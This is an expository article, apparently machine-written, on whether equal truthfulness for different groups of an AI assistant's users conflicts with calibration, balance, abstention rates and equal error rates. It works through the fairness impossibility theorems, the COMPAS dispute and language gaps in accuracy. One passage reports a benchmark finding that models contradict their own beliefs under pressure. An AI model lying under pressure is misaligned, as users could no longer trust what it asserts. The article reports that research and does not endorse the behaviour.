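# Whether equal truthfulness across user groups conflicts with other fairness criteria

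## What is being compared, and why groups of users differ

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people equally, and of what "equally" should mean when reasonable definitions conflict. Most of its theory concerns scores that predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise a similar problem. Their users differ in language, schooling and country, and their answers are right more often for some users than for others. A developer might want an assistant to be equally accurate, equally reliable in the confidence it expresses, and equally useful for all users. Mathematical results on risk scores suggest that these aims can be incompatible.

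Suppose a person in Lagos asks an assistant for Nigeria's total fertility rate, and a person in Leeds asks for Britain's. Both write in English, and official statistics cover both countries. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on questions of this kind. Native speakers of Nigerian languages and statistics experts wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, and the team put each question to the models in three versions, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% correct on the British and American versions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored 66–79% on the British and American versions and no more than 29% on the Nigerian ones.

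The size of the gap depends on the subject. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report, so the test covers a narrow range of knowledge. When the team asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, it answered 26% of the statistical questions correctly, compared with 96% of those on culture and 98% of those on politics.

### Terms

A user group is a set of users who share a trait, such as language, schooling or country, and whose service is compared with that of others. Hausa speakers and people who left school at sixteen are examples. Accuracy is the share of a group's questions that the assistant answers correctly when it answers all of them. If it gets 20 of a group's 100 questions right, its accuracy for that group is 20%.

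Truthfulness is the degree to which what the assistant asserts is true, measured as accuracy among the answers it gives. An assistant that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right has a truthfulness of 75%. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty. They call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a paranoid referee who sincerely but wrongly believes there was a bribe, and whose call is therefore honest but not truthful.

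Truthfulness and honesty also differ when measured. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, then checked whether it contradicted that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). An assistant that gives its best estimate to the users in Lagos and Leeds is equally honest with both groups, but may still tell one group more falsehoods. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because an outsider can check a statement against the facts without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something.

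Confidence is the probability the assistant assigns to its answer being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe several ways to obtain it. Researchers can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, ask the model to state it ("I am 80% sure"), or infer it from behaviour such as hedging. These methods can give different results, and ordinary users see only the text.

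Calibration means that answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Calibration within groups is stricter, because confidence must match accuracy for each group separately. Suppose an assistant reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 80% of the time for one group and 40% of the time for another of equal size. It is calibrated over all users together, but underconfident for the first group and overconfident for the second.

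Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when the assistant's confidence is too low. The assistant answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.7, it withholds an answer at 0.65. The share answered, called coverage in the technical literature, is the fraction of a group's questions that the assistant answers. The error rate among answers, called selective risk, is the fraction of those answers that are wrong.

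*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models to show why these last quantities should be considered together. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is more truthful, but it gives about 5 correct answers per 100 questions, while the second gives 72. The second might be just as truthful as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. Similarly, a developer could make an assistant equally truthful for users in Lagos and Leeds by having it withhold most answers about Nigeria.

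### Three sources of difference

Some groups may ask questions that are harder for the assistant. For example, Nigeria's fertility rate is easy for a person to look up in the official tables, but it is hard for the model because of what it learned during training.

Groups may also ask the same questions in a language or style that the model handles worse. Afolabi and colleagues had every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. One of them asks for the age range of the women interviewed in Nigeria's 2024 health survey. All eight models answered it correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. Because the team varied both the language and the country, the two sources of difference can be read side by side:

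| Average accuracy of eight models | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Question in Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |

Asking in Yorùbá lowers accuracy by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22–24 points on questions about the other two countries. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that switching language reduces accuracy most where a model knows more. But the proportional loss is similar for all three countries, at a little under half of the correct answers. Letting the models reply in English to questions about Nigeria asked in the four Nigerian languages changed average accuracy by less than two points in each language, so difficulty phrasing replies cannot explain much of the shortfall.

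Finally, groups may differ in how much they already know. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that users bring different goals, expertise and cultural backgrounds to the same system. This prior knowledge affects the gain, meaning how many more questions a user gets right with the assistant than without it. Someone who would get 70 of 100 questions right alone and 80 with help gains 10, while someone who goes from 20 to 50 gains 30, even though the assistant may well be less accurate for the second person.

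Prior knowledge also affects whether users notice an error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that non-expert users cannot easily detect an invented clinical fact or a wrong dosage, whereas a physician might. Prior knowledge can also affect how accurate the answers are, because it influences how people phrase their questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on current news. Models that answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly fell to 19–70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. The study did not sort users by knowledge, but people who know little about a subject are presumably more likely to include a false premise in their questions.

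### Different questions and the same question

How to interpret a gap in accuracy between groups depends on whether they asked the same questions. In the main test by Suzgun and colleagues, they did not. The test used 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from six regional BBC services in February 2026, and accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% elsewhere. Each region's questions came from its own articles, so the Hindi set may have been harder. The choice of sources may also have contributed, since chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Whatever the cause, people who follow the news in Hindi get worse answers, but a developer cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone what to fix.

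Asking the same questions in two languages removes part of this uncertainty, and sometimes the gap disappears. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 medical examination questions correctly in Spanish and the same number in English. Equal totals can still hide differences on individual questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) used 433 questions in Persian and English and found no significant difference in pooled accuracy between the languages. Yet each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, about equally often in each direction, so the differences cancelled out. The two groups of users would get equally accurate answers on average, but many individual users would get a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly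 in the other language.

A question can become harder for a model when it is translated, so using translated questions does not entirely settle the matter. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared English with 16 African languages on translated examination questions, using seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Grimbly measured how often the models were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the African level, the gap almost vanished. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.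 The gap could therefore come from weaker confidence signals in those languages or from questions becoming harder for the model once translated.

The cleanest comparison changes only the asker and keeps even the wording fixed. Some experiments do this by attaching different user biographies to an identical question.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theory relevant to these gaps grew out of an argument about American courts. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend,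 47.7% of white defendants had been labelled lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed this, and so did Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in a September 2016 reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared rearrest rates among defendants with the same risk label. Police rearrested 29% of low-risk white defendants and 35% of low-risk black defendants. At medium risk the figures were 53% and 56%, and at high risk 73% and 75%. Defendants with the same label were thus about equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race, which is approximately what calibration within groups requires.

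Both sides were describing the same scores, but Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* that they counted the same mistakes as shares of different totals. Calibration concerns the share of people with a given score who were rearrested. ProPublica's error rate is the share of people not rearrested who had a high score, which was 805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The two measures differ because the groups have different base rates, meaning how common the predicted outcome is in each group. In the data that Flores and colleagues used, the base rate was 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A higher base rate puts more people above the cut-off, including some who will not be rearrested, and leaves fewer people in the not-rearrested total by which the error rate is divided.

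Conversely, a tool with equal error rates across groups can make predictions that are less reliable for one of them. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, constructed an example in which half of the women on parole succeed and a third of the men do. For both sexes, their imaginary tool misjudges 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail. Its predictions of success are wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men, solely because the base rates differ.

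ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of scholars independently concluded that a score cannot in general satisfy both demands when base rates differ. One of the papers was *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who also reinterpreted the COMPAS scores to equalize error rates between black and white defendants. Accuracy stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, but a prediction no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

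For an assistant, confidence corresponds to the risk score and a correct answer corresponds to rearrest, so the base rate is the group's accuracy. On the questions about national statistics, it is 20% for one country and about 50% for the others, a wider gap than in Broward County. Developers can raise an assistant's accuracy for a group, for instance by adding the missing statistics to its training data, whereas the makers of a risk score do not control how often police rearrest people.

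### Four candidates for priority

If the aims conflict, one has to take priority, and there are four candidates. Equal accuracy requires that the users in Lagos and Leeds get right answers equally often. Calibration within groups allows accuracy to differ but requires a confidence of 0.8 to mean the same in both places. Equal helpfulness compares how much each group gains from the assistant over what it could have found out without it. Priority for the worst-served group favours the design that does most for the users who fare worst, even if a gap remains. It gives no credit for levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off while nobody gains.

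## What the impossibility theorems prove about an assistant's answers

A developer has to rank these four candidates only if an assistant cannot satisfy them all. Several mathematical results published in 2016 and 2017 show which aims conflict for risk scores. The proofs hold for any probability assigned to a yes-or-no outcome, not just for risk scores used in courts, so they also apply to an assistant's confidence that its answer is right.

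Suppose two groups of users each ask an assistant 100 questions. The assistant answers easy questions with confidence 0.95 and gets 95% right, and it answers hard ones with confidence 0.5 and gets half right. Group A asks 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, while group B asks 40 easy and 60 hard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (confidence 0.95) | 80, of which 76 right | 40, of which 38 right |
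| Hard questions (confidence 0.5) | 20, of which 10 right | 60, of which 30 right |
| Accuracy | 86% | 68% |
| Average confidence on right answers | 0.898 | 0.751 |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 0.629 | 0.528 |

The assistant handles an easy question the same way whoever asks it, and its confidence is calibrated within both groups. But its average confidence in its right answers is much lower for group B, because more of the right answers it gives that group are lucky guesses on hard questions.

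### Calibration and balance

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) studies three conditions that a fair score might meet: calibration within groups and two conditions that together make up balance. For an assistant, balance means that the average confidence of right answers is the same in every group, and so is the average confidence of wrong answers. If calibration fails for one group, a reader has reason to interpret the same confidence differently depending on who asked. If balance fails, equally correct answers carry different average confidence in different groups.

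The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof takes a few lines. Let m be a group's accuracy, x the average confidence on its right answers and y the average confidence on its wrong ones. If 100 answers each carry confidence 0.8, their confidences add up to 80, and calibration means that 80 of them are right. The same holds at every other level, so a group's average confidence equals its accuracy. But a fraction m of the answers are right and a fraction 1 − m are wrong, so the average confidence is also m·x + (1 − m)·y. Therefore

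m·x + (1 − m)·y = m.

In group A, 0.86 × 0.898 + 0.14 × 0.629 = 0.86, and in group B, 0.68 × 0.751 + 0.32 × 0.528 = 0.68. Now suppose that balance holds too, so that both groups have the same x and y, while their accuracies differ. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

(m_A − m_B)(x − y) = m_A − m_B,

and dividing by the difference in accuracy leaves x − y = 1. Two probabilities can differ by 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0.

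At that point, confidence is 100% for every right answer and zero for every wrong one. A risk score would have to predict exactly who will reoffend. An assistant would have to detect and flag all of its own mistakes, but it could still get 14 of group A's questions and 32 of group B's wrong. If it withheld those answers, it would never tell either group a falsehood, but it would answer 86% of group A's questions and only 68% of group B's.

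The result holds whether a developer reads the confidence from the model's word probabilities or prompts the model for it, and whether or not the model's input includes the user's group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### Equal accuracy as a way out

Equal accuracy removes the conflict among the three conditions and is not itself one of them. A developer who wants both calibration and balance for users in Lagos and Leeds therefore has a reason to want equal accuracy too, because an assistant with imperfect confidence cannot have both without it.

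The maker of a risk score mostly can't use this way out, but the builder of an assistant can, by changing the assistant's accuracy for a group over time. Kleinberg and colleagues take the outcomes as given, so their theorem constrains a finished model on a fixed set of questions as tightly as it constrains COMPAS. The theorem also doesn't restrict how the accuracies become equal. If the builder made the assistant worse for group A until it too got 68% right, the obstacle would disappear, but no one would be better off.

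Unless confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, calibration and balance can both hold only if the assistant is equally accurate for both groups, but equal accuracy is not sufficient. Suppose the assistant gets 70% of answers right in each group. In the first group, it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. In the second, it gives half the answers 1.0 and half 0.4, and both levels are calibrated. Right answers then have an average confidence of 0.70 in the first group and 0.83 in the second, while wrong answers average 0.70 and 0.40, so balance fails. The assistant's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones only in the second group.

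This could easily happen to a builder trying to help group B. Suppose more training raises accuracy on group B's hard questions from 50% to 80%, and confidence on them rises to match. Group B's overall accuracy is now 86%, the same as group A's. Its right answers have an average confidence of 0.866, close to group A's 0.898. But its wrong answers average 0.821, compared with 0.629 in group A, so users in group B get much less warning of a mistake. Calibration and balance would both hold if the builder instead made 40 of group B's hard questions easy, because the two groups would then have the same mixture of confidence levels.

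Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when accuracy is equal across groups, giving every answer the same confidence is always a trivial solution. An assistant that was 86% accurate in both groups and always reported a confidence of 0.86 would be calibrated and balanced, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

A developer might also want the assistant to express the same average confidence to each user group. This conflicts with calibration whenever the assistant's accuracy differs between groups, because a calibrated assistant's average confidence for each group equals its accuracy for that group. In the example, calibration requires an average confidence of 0.86 for one group and 0.68 for the other.

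### Answering or abstaining

Most users see an answer or a refusal and never a number, so the threshold matters more to them than the confidence itself. Let the assistant answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. It then answers all the easy questions and none of the hard ones:

| Threshold of 0.9 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 80% | 40% |
| Truthfulness | 95% | 95% |
| Right answers withheld | 10 of 86 (12%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
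| Wrong answers asserted | 4 of 14 (29%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |

A withheld right answer is one that the assistant would have got right had it answered. Truthfulness is equal and everything else differs, which follows from a formula that Chouldechova derived in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let t be truthfulness, w the share of right answers withheld and f the share of wrong answers asserted. Out of all the group's questions, the assistant asserts a right answer to a fraction m(1 − w) and a wrong one to a fraction (1 − m)f. Among the answers it gives, wrong and right ones stand in the ratio (1 − t) to t. Equating the two ratios and rearranging gives

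f = m/(1 − m) × (1 − t)/t × (1 − w).

For group A this is 6.143 × 0.0526 × 0.884 = 0.286, and for group B it is 2.125 × 0.0526 × 0.559 = 0.0625. Both values match the table. If two groups have the same t but a different m, they cannot have both the same f and the same w unless the assistant asserts no wrong answers, so that f is zero in both groups, or never answers.

The same formula explains the dispute over COMPAS, but it has different implications for an assistant. A high risk score harms a defendant whether or not it is accurate, and the two imbalances that ProPublica reported both worked against black defendants. High confidence in an answer helps the user when the answer is right and harms the user when it is wrong. In the example, the assistant answers group A more readily both when its answer would be right and when it would be wrong, so group A hears more truths and more falsehoods.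 Per 100 questions, group B hears 2 falsehoods instead of 4, but also 38 truths instead of 76, so its lower error rate of 6%, against 29% for group A, does not by itself make it better off. If every truth does the same good and every falsehood the same harm, group B is better off only when a falsehood does more than 19 times as much harm as a truth does good, and in that case the assistant should not be answering at confidence 0.95 at all.

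In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of all questions on which a model withholds a right answer as its accuracy minus the share it answers times its truthfulness. That gives 0.86 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.10 for group A and 0.68 − 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.30 for group B. Their paper compares languages, and they note that a model can be well calibrated in each of two languages without being equally confident in both.

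Truthfulness is equal in the table because only one confidence level lies above 0.9. Calibration does not guarantee this. If the threshold were 0.4, the same calibrated assistant would answer everything, and its truthfulness would be 86% for group A and 68% for group B. Chouldechova makes the same point about risk scores. A calibrated score can pass a fairness test at each value but fail it when everyone above a cut-off is taken together, because the groups' scores can be distributed differently above the cut-off. A calibrated assistant that uses the same threshold for both groups may therefore give one group a higher share of false answers.

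### Share answered against truthfulness

Users in group B might reasonably complain that the assistant refuses 60% of their questions. To answer 80% for both groups, the developer would have to lower group B's threshold so that the assistant also answered 40 of its 60 hard questions. Truthfulness would stay at 95% for group A but fall to 72.5% (58 right answers out of 80) for group B. The assistant would withhold nearly equal shares of the right answers, 12% in group A and 15% in group B, but it would assert 29% of the wrong answers in group A and 69% in group B.

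This conflict arises whenever confidence is calibrated in both groups and group A's confidence is higher at every rank, with each group's answers ranked from most to least confident. If the assistant answers the same share of each group's questions, starting from the top, the expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences in those answers. This sum is larger for group A, so truthfulness is unequal. To make it equal, the assistant has to go further down group A's list or stop earlier on group B's, and then the shares differ. In the worked example, the two groups tie on the first 40 ranks, so the conflict begins once the assistant answers more than 40% of questions.

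The argument assumes that the assistant first answers the questions it is most confident about, and a developer can restore equality by dropping that rule. Both groups could have 40% of their questions answered with 95% truthfulness if the assistant refused half of group A's easy questions. Group A would lose 38 right answers and group B would gain nothing. If the assistant answers 60% of each group's questions, it can equalize truthfulness only by answering all 20 of group A's hard questions and just 40 of its easy ones, which brings both groups to 80%. Above 60%, no selection of questions works because group A's remaining answers are too accurate, so the developer would have to corrupt the answers themselves.

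Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied a similar problem in image-recognition models that may decline to classify a picture. They proved that the share of pictures classified is equal across groups at every confidence threshold if and only if confidence is statistically independent of group. A calibrated assistant with unequal accuracy across groups can't meet this condition, because its average confidence differs between them. The share of questions it answers must therefore differ between groups at some thresholds, though it may be equal at others.

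They also give a formula for the average shortfall. It uses the chance that a random answer from the group has higher confidence than a random answer from outside it, counting ties as half. The average shortfall is the distance of that chance from one half, multiplied by the proportion of questions from outside the group. In the example, the chance is 0.3 for group B and half the questions come from outside it, so the average shortfall is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. As the threshold moves from answering nothing to answering everything, group B's share answered is on average 10 points below the overall share and 20 points below group A's.

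Adding random noise to the confidence weakens its link with group and can narrow the gap in the share of questions answered. Sahoo and colleagues use noise as a baseline because a method of evening out abstention has achieved little if noise does as well. But noise also makes confidence less informative about which answers are right. In the extreme case, the assistant would choose at random which 80% of questions to answer. It would answer an equal share of each group's questions, but truthfulness would still be unequal, at 86% and 68%. Group B would also be worse off than when the assistant chose its best 80 questions.

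A common limit on the error rate among answers has the opposite drawback, because the assistant generally has to refuse more questions from a group for which it makes more mistakes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied one limit to three small language models on the same science questions. When the models answered everything, their error rates were 12.6%, 17.6% and 22.3%. With a threshold set to keep errors below 10%, they answered 85%, 70% and 29% of the questions. These differences are between models, not groups of users, and the last model's share was also lower because it spread its probability thinly over the options even when it was right.

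Abstention can also widen an existing gap between groups. In the worked example, the gap in truthfulness is 18 points when the assistant answers everything and 22.5 points when it answers only the best 80% for each group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documented such widening and called it insidious because average accuracy generally improves while the gap grows. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate for all groups when they answered everything. Equal accuracy therefore eases this conflict too, but does not remove it, as the group with confidence fixed at 0.7 shows.

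### One half of balance at a time

If calibration and full balance are incompatible, a developer might settle for half of balance, for instance by requiring only that wrong answers carry the same average confidence in both groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked when this is possible. They rearranged the equation from the earlier proof to link the two kinds of error:

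1 − x = (1 − m)/m × y.

The left side is how far confidence on right answers falls short of 1, and y is the confidence on wrong answers. The multiplier is 0.163 for group A and 0.471 for group B. If the two groups had the same y, group B's shortfall would be almost three times group A's. Equalizing one kind of error between the groups therefore makes the other kind unequal, unless both kinds are zero.

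Pleiss and colleagues extended this to any weighted sum of the two errors. If confidence is calibrated and base rates differ, a developer can equalize at most one such sum across groups. In the worked example, the groups' sums are already equal if the developer treats confidence in wrong answers as about 1.46 times as bad as a lack of confidence in right ones, but unequal if the developer weighs the errors differently.

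Pleiss and colleagues propose withholding information to equalize a chosen error while keeping calibration. The system replaces a random portion of one group's scores with that group's base rate. They proved that no calibrated method has lower errors, provided the original scores are already as informative as the developer can make them. The group that loses information is the one with less of the chosen error, which for an assistant can be the group with lower accuracy. In the example, average confidence on wrong answers is 0.629 in group A and 0.528 in group B. To raise group B's figure to 0.629, the assistant would have to report group B's base rate, 0.68, for a random 66% of its answers to that group. Average confidence on group B's right answers would fall from 0.751 to 0.704, further below group A's 0.898. With a confidence threshold of 0.9 for answering, the assistant would answer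 about 14% of group B's questions, down from 40%.

Sometimes an assistant cannot achieve even one half of balance while staying calibrated. To equalize confidence on right answers, it would have to lower group A's average from 0.898 to group B's 0.751. But even if it ignored all differences among group A's questions and reported 0.86 each time, the average on right answers would still be 0.86. Equalizing the averages would require better information about group B's answers or higher accuracy for group B. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. They could not equalize the average scores of black and white defendants who did not reoffend while keeping calibration, because the required scores for white defendants would have been worse than using the base rate alone.

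In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) also used COMPAS, but they kept its scores calibrated and eliminated the difference in error rates. This is consistent with the finding of Pleiss and colleagues, who compared average scores, because Reich and Vijaykumar compared how many people fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. The impossibility applies when the same output must be calibrated and have equal error rates. It is weaker when the score must be calibrated and only the decision based on it must have equal error rates.

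A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a small numerical example that can easily be adapted to an assistant. Suppose that, if it answered every question, an assistant would get 40 of one group's 50 questions right and 10 of another's. In both groups, it gives all the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, and withholds the rest, so its error rates are equal. Of the answers it gives, 40 of 42 are right in one group and 10 of 18 in the other. If it reports these proportions as its confidence in the answers it gives, and zero for those it withholds, it is calibrated. But its confidence in right answers is 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other, and its truthfulness is just as unequal.

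The assistant in the worked example can also equalize error rates. It answers 71% of group A's easy questions and refuses the group's other questions. For group B, it answers all the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones. In both groups it then asserts 62% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. To stay calibrated with a common threshold of 0.8, it reports each batch's actual accuracy as its confidence, which is 0.95 for group A's answered questions and 0.74 for its refused ones, and 0.87 and 0.50 for group B's. It is hard to see why anyone would want equal error rates achieved this way, because group A loses more than 23 answers that were 95% reliable, group B gets about 9 answers that are only 50% reliable, and truthfulness still differs, at 95% for group A and 87% for group B.

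### An accounting identity

The theorems show that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount. They assume only that the score is calibrated over everyone together, and they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = squared error × difference in group share.

The squared error is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference in group share is group A's share of all right answers minus its share of all wrong answers. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the total unfairness budget.

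Imbalance has one part for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each part is the gap between the groups' average confidence on those answers, multiplied by the proportion of all answers that are of that kind, by group A's share of them, and by group B's share. The gap therefore counts more when such answers are common and the two groups are evenly represented among them. Miscalibration compares the groups' accuracy at each confidence level and weights the gaps in the same way.

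In the worked example, the squared error averages 0.0475 on the 120 easy questions and 0.25 on the 80 hard ones, for an overall average of 0.1285. Group A accounts for 86 of the 154 right answers (55.8%) and 14 of the 46 wrong ones (30.4%), a difference of 0.254. The budget is therefore 0.1285 × 0.254, or about 0.0327. Miscalibration is zero, so imbalance makes up the whole budget. The gap of 0.146 on right answers contributes 0.146 × 0.77 × 0.558 × 0.442 = 0.0278, and the gap of 0.100 on wrong answers contributes 0.100 × 0.23 × 0.304 × 0.696 = 0.0049, for a total of 0.0327.

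The proof splits up the statistical association between group and outcome in two ways, once by confidence and once by outcome. An intermediate step gives a simpler formula for the budget. For two groups of equal size, the budget is a quarter of the accuracy gap multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the average confidence on all right answers minus the average confidence on all wrong ones. In the example, s is 0.833 − 0.559 = 0.274, which gives the same budget as before, 0.18/4 × 0.726 = 0.0327. The budget is zero only if the accuracy gap is zero or s is 1, and these are the two exceptions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

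Changing how the assistant reports its confidence can shift unfairness between imbalance and miscalibration, and may increase the total. If the assistant reported 0.77 for every answer, which is its accuracy over both groups, balance would be perfect. But 0.77 would be too low for group A and too high for group B, and the budget would rise to 0.045 because the confidence would be less informative. Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version of the result for yes-or-no decisions, which covers abstention. In that version, the score is the overall accuracy on either the answered questions or the withheld ones, and miscalibration includes any gap in truthfulness between groups.

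| Design | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 or 0.5, or a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 0.0327 | 0.0327 |
| Confidence of 0.77 for every answer | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0450 |
| 80% answered for both groups | 0.0450 | −0.0046 | 0.0404 |

The negative entry arises because the assistant now asserts wrong answers far more readily to group B than to group A. In the identity, unfairness in opposite directions cancels out, so a small total does not prove that each group is treated well. Elzayn and Goldin say explicitly that this cancellation is arithmetic and does not imply ethical approval. The identity takes this simple form only for outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong. A partly right answer would need the more general version.

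### Which criteria can hold together

The table below assumes that confidence is informative but imperfect and that the assistant asserts some wrong answers. Every row except the last also assumes that the groups' accuracies differ. "Equal error rates" means that the assistant withholds the same share of right answers in both groups and asserts the same share of wrong ones.

| Criteria | Can they hold together? | In the worked example |
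|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups + balance | No | Right answers carry 0.898 and 0.751 |
| Calibration within groups + one half of balance | Sometimes, by making one group's confidence less informative | Possible for wrong answers, impossible for right ones |
| Calibration within groups + equal truthfulness | Yes, but calibration does not ensure it | 95% for both at a threshold of 0.9 |
| Calibration within groups + equal share answered | Yes with separate thresholds, but not at every common threshold | 80% for both with a lower threshold for group B |
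| Calibration within groups + equal error rates | Sometimes, with unequal truthfulness | Possible at a threshold of 0.8, with truthfulness of 95% and 87% |
| Equal truthfulness + equal error rates | No | At 95% truthfulness, 29% and 6% of wrong answers asserted |
| Equal share answered + equal error rates | Only if the assistant answers as readily when wrong as when right | With equal error rates, 57% and 49% answered |
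| Equal truthfulness + equal share answered, with or without calibration | If one group's confidence is higher throughout, only by discarding good answers or information | 95% for both at a share of 40%, with half of group A's easy questions refused |
| Calibration within groups + equal truthfulness + equal error rates | No | Ruled out by Chouldechova's formula |
| Equal accuracy + calibration within groups + balance | Yes, but equal accuracy does not ensure it | Holds if group B's questions become as easy as group A's |

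## The view that equal accuracy comes first

Equal accuracy eases the conflict between calibration and balance, and there is also a moral case for it that does not depend on the theorems. True answers help people run their lives and take part in politics, so the chance of getting one should not depend on a person's language, schooling or country.

In *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge*, Kurtulmuş and Irzık make this argument about institutions such as schools, libraries and the media. By knowledge they mean only true belief. People need it to decide how to live, to carry out their plans and to hold governments to account, and their access to it depends on institutions they do not individually control. They conclude that it is unjust to organize these institutions in a way that systematically denies some people the opportunity to learn what they need to know. They add that unequal knowledge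 can produce unequal political power. They wrote before chatbots were widespread, but an assistant that many people consult about health, law and politics is plausibly one of these institutions.

Kurtulmuş and Irzık's argument covers only questions that bear on people's life plans or on the common good and that people cannot easily settle for themselves. It excludes whether it is raining, for example, because people can look outside. They also say that they are not mainly concerned with bringing about a specific distribution of opportunities. On their view, two groups could have somewhat unequal access to information, as long as both could find out what they need.

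### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a predictive model that works worse for disadvantaged groups can be unjust in itself, before anyone uses it to make a decision. Under their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

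Tools for understanding the world, from cameras to medical research, have tended to work better for people who are already better off, because their makers treat those people's experiences as normal. Proponents of this view argue that developers should help remedy that history. They also argue that developers should avoid adding to it, since tools that work badly for disadvantaged people help keep them disadvantaged.

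Lazar and Stone reject the view that only decisions can be unjust and that a developer should therefore wait to see what people do with a prediction. People often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, and this justification is circular if they then judge the prediction by the decisions it leads to. Engineers might also adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society, which would bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone therefore suggest testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the decisions to those with the authority to make them.

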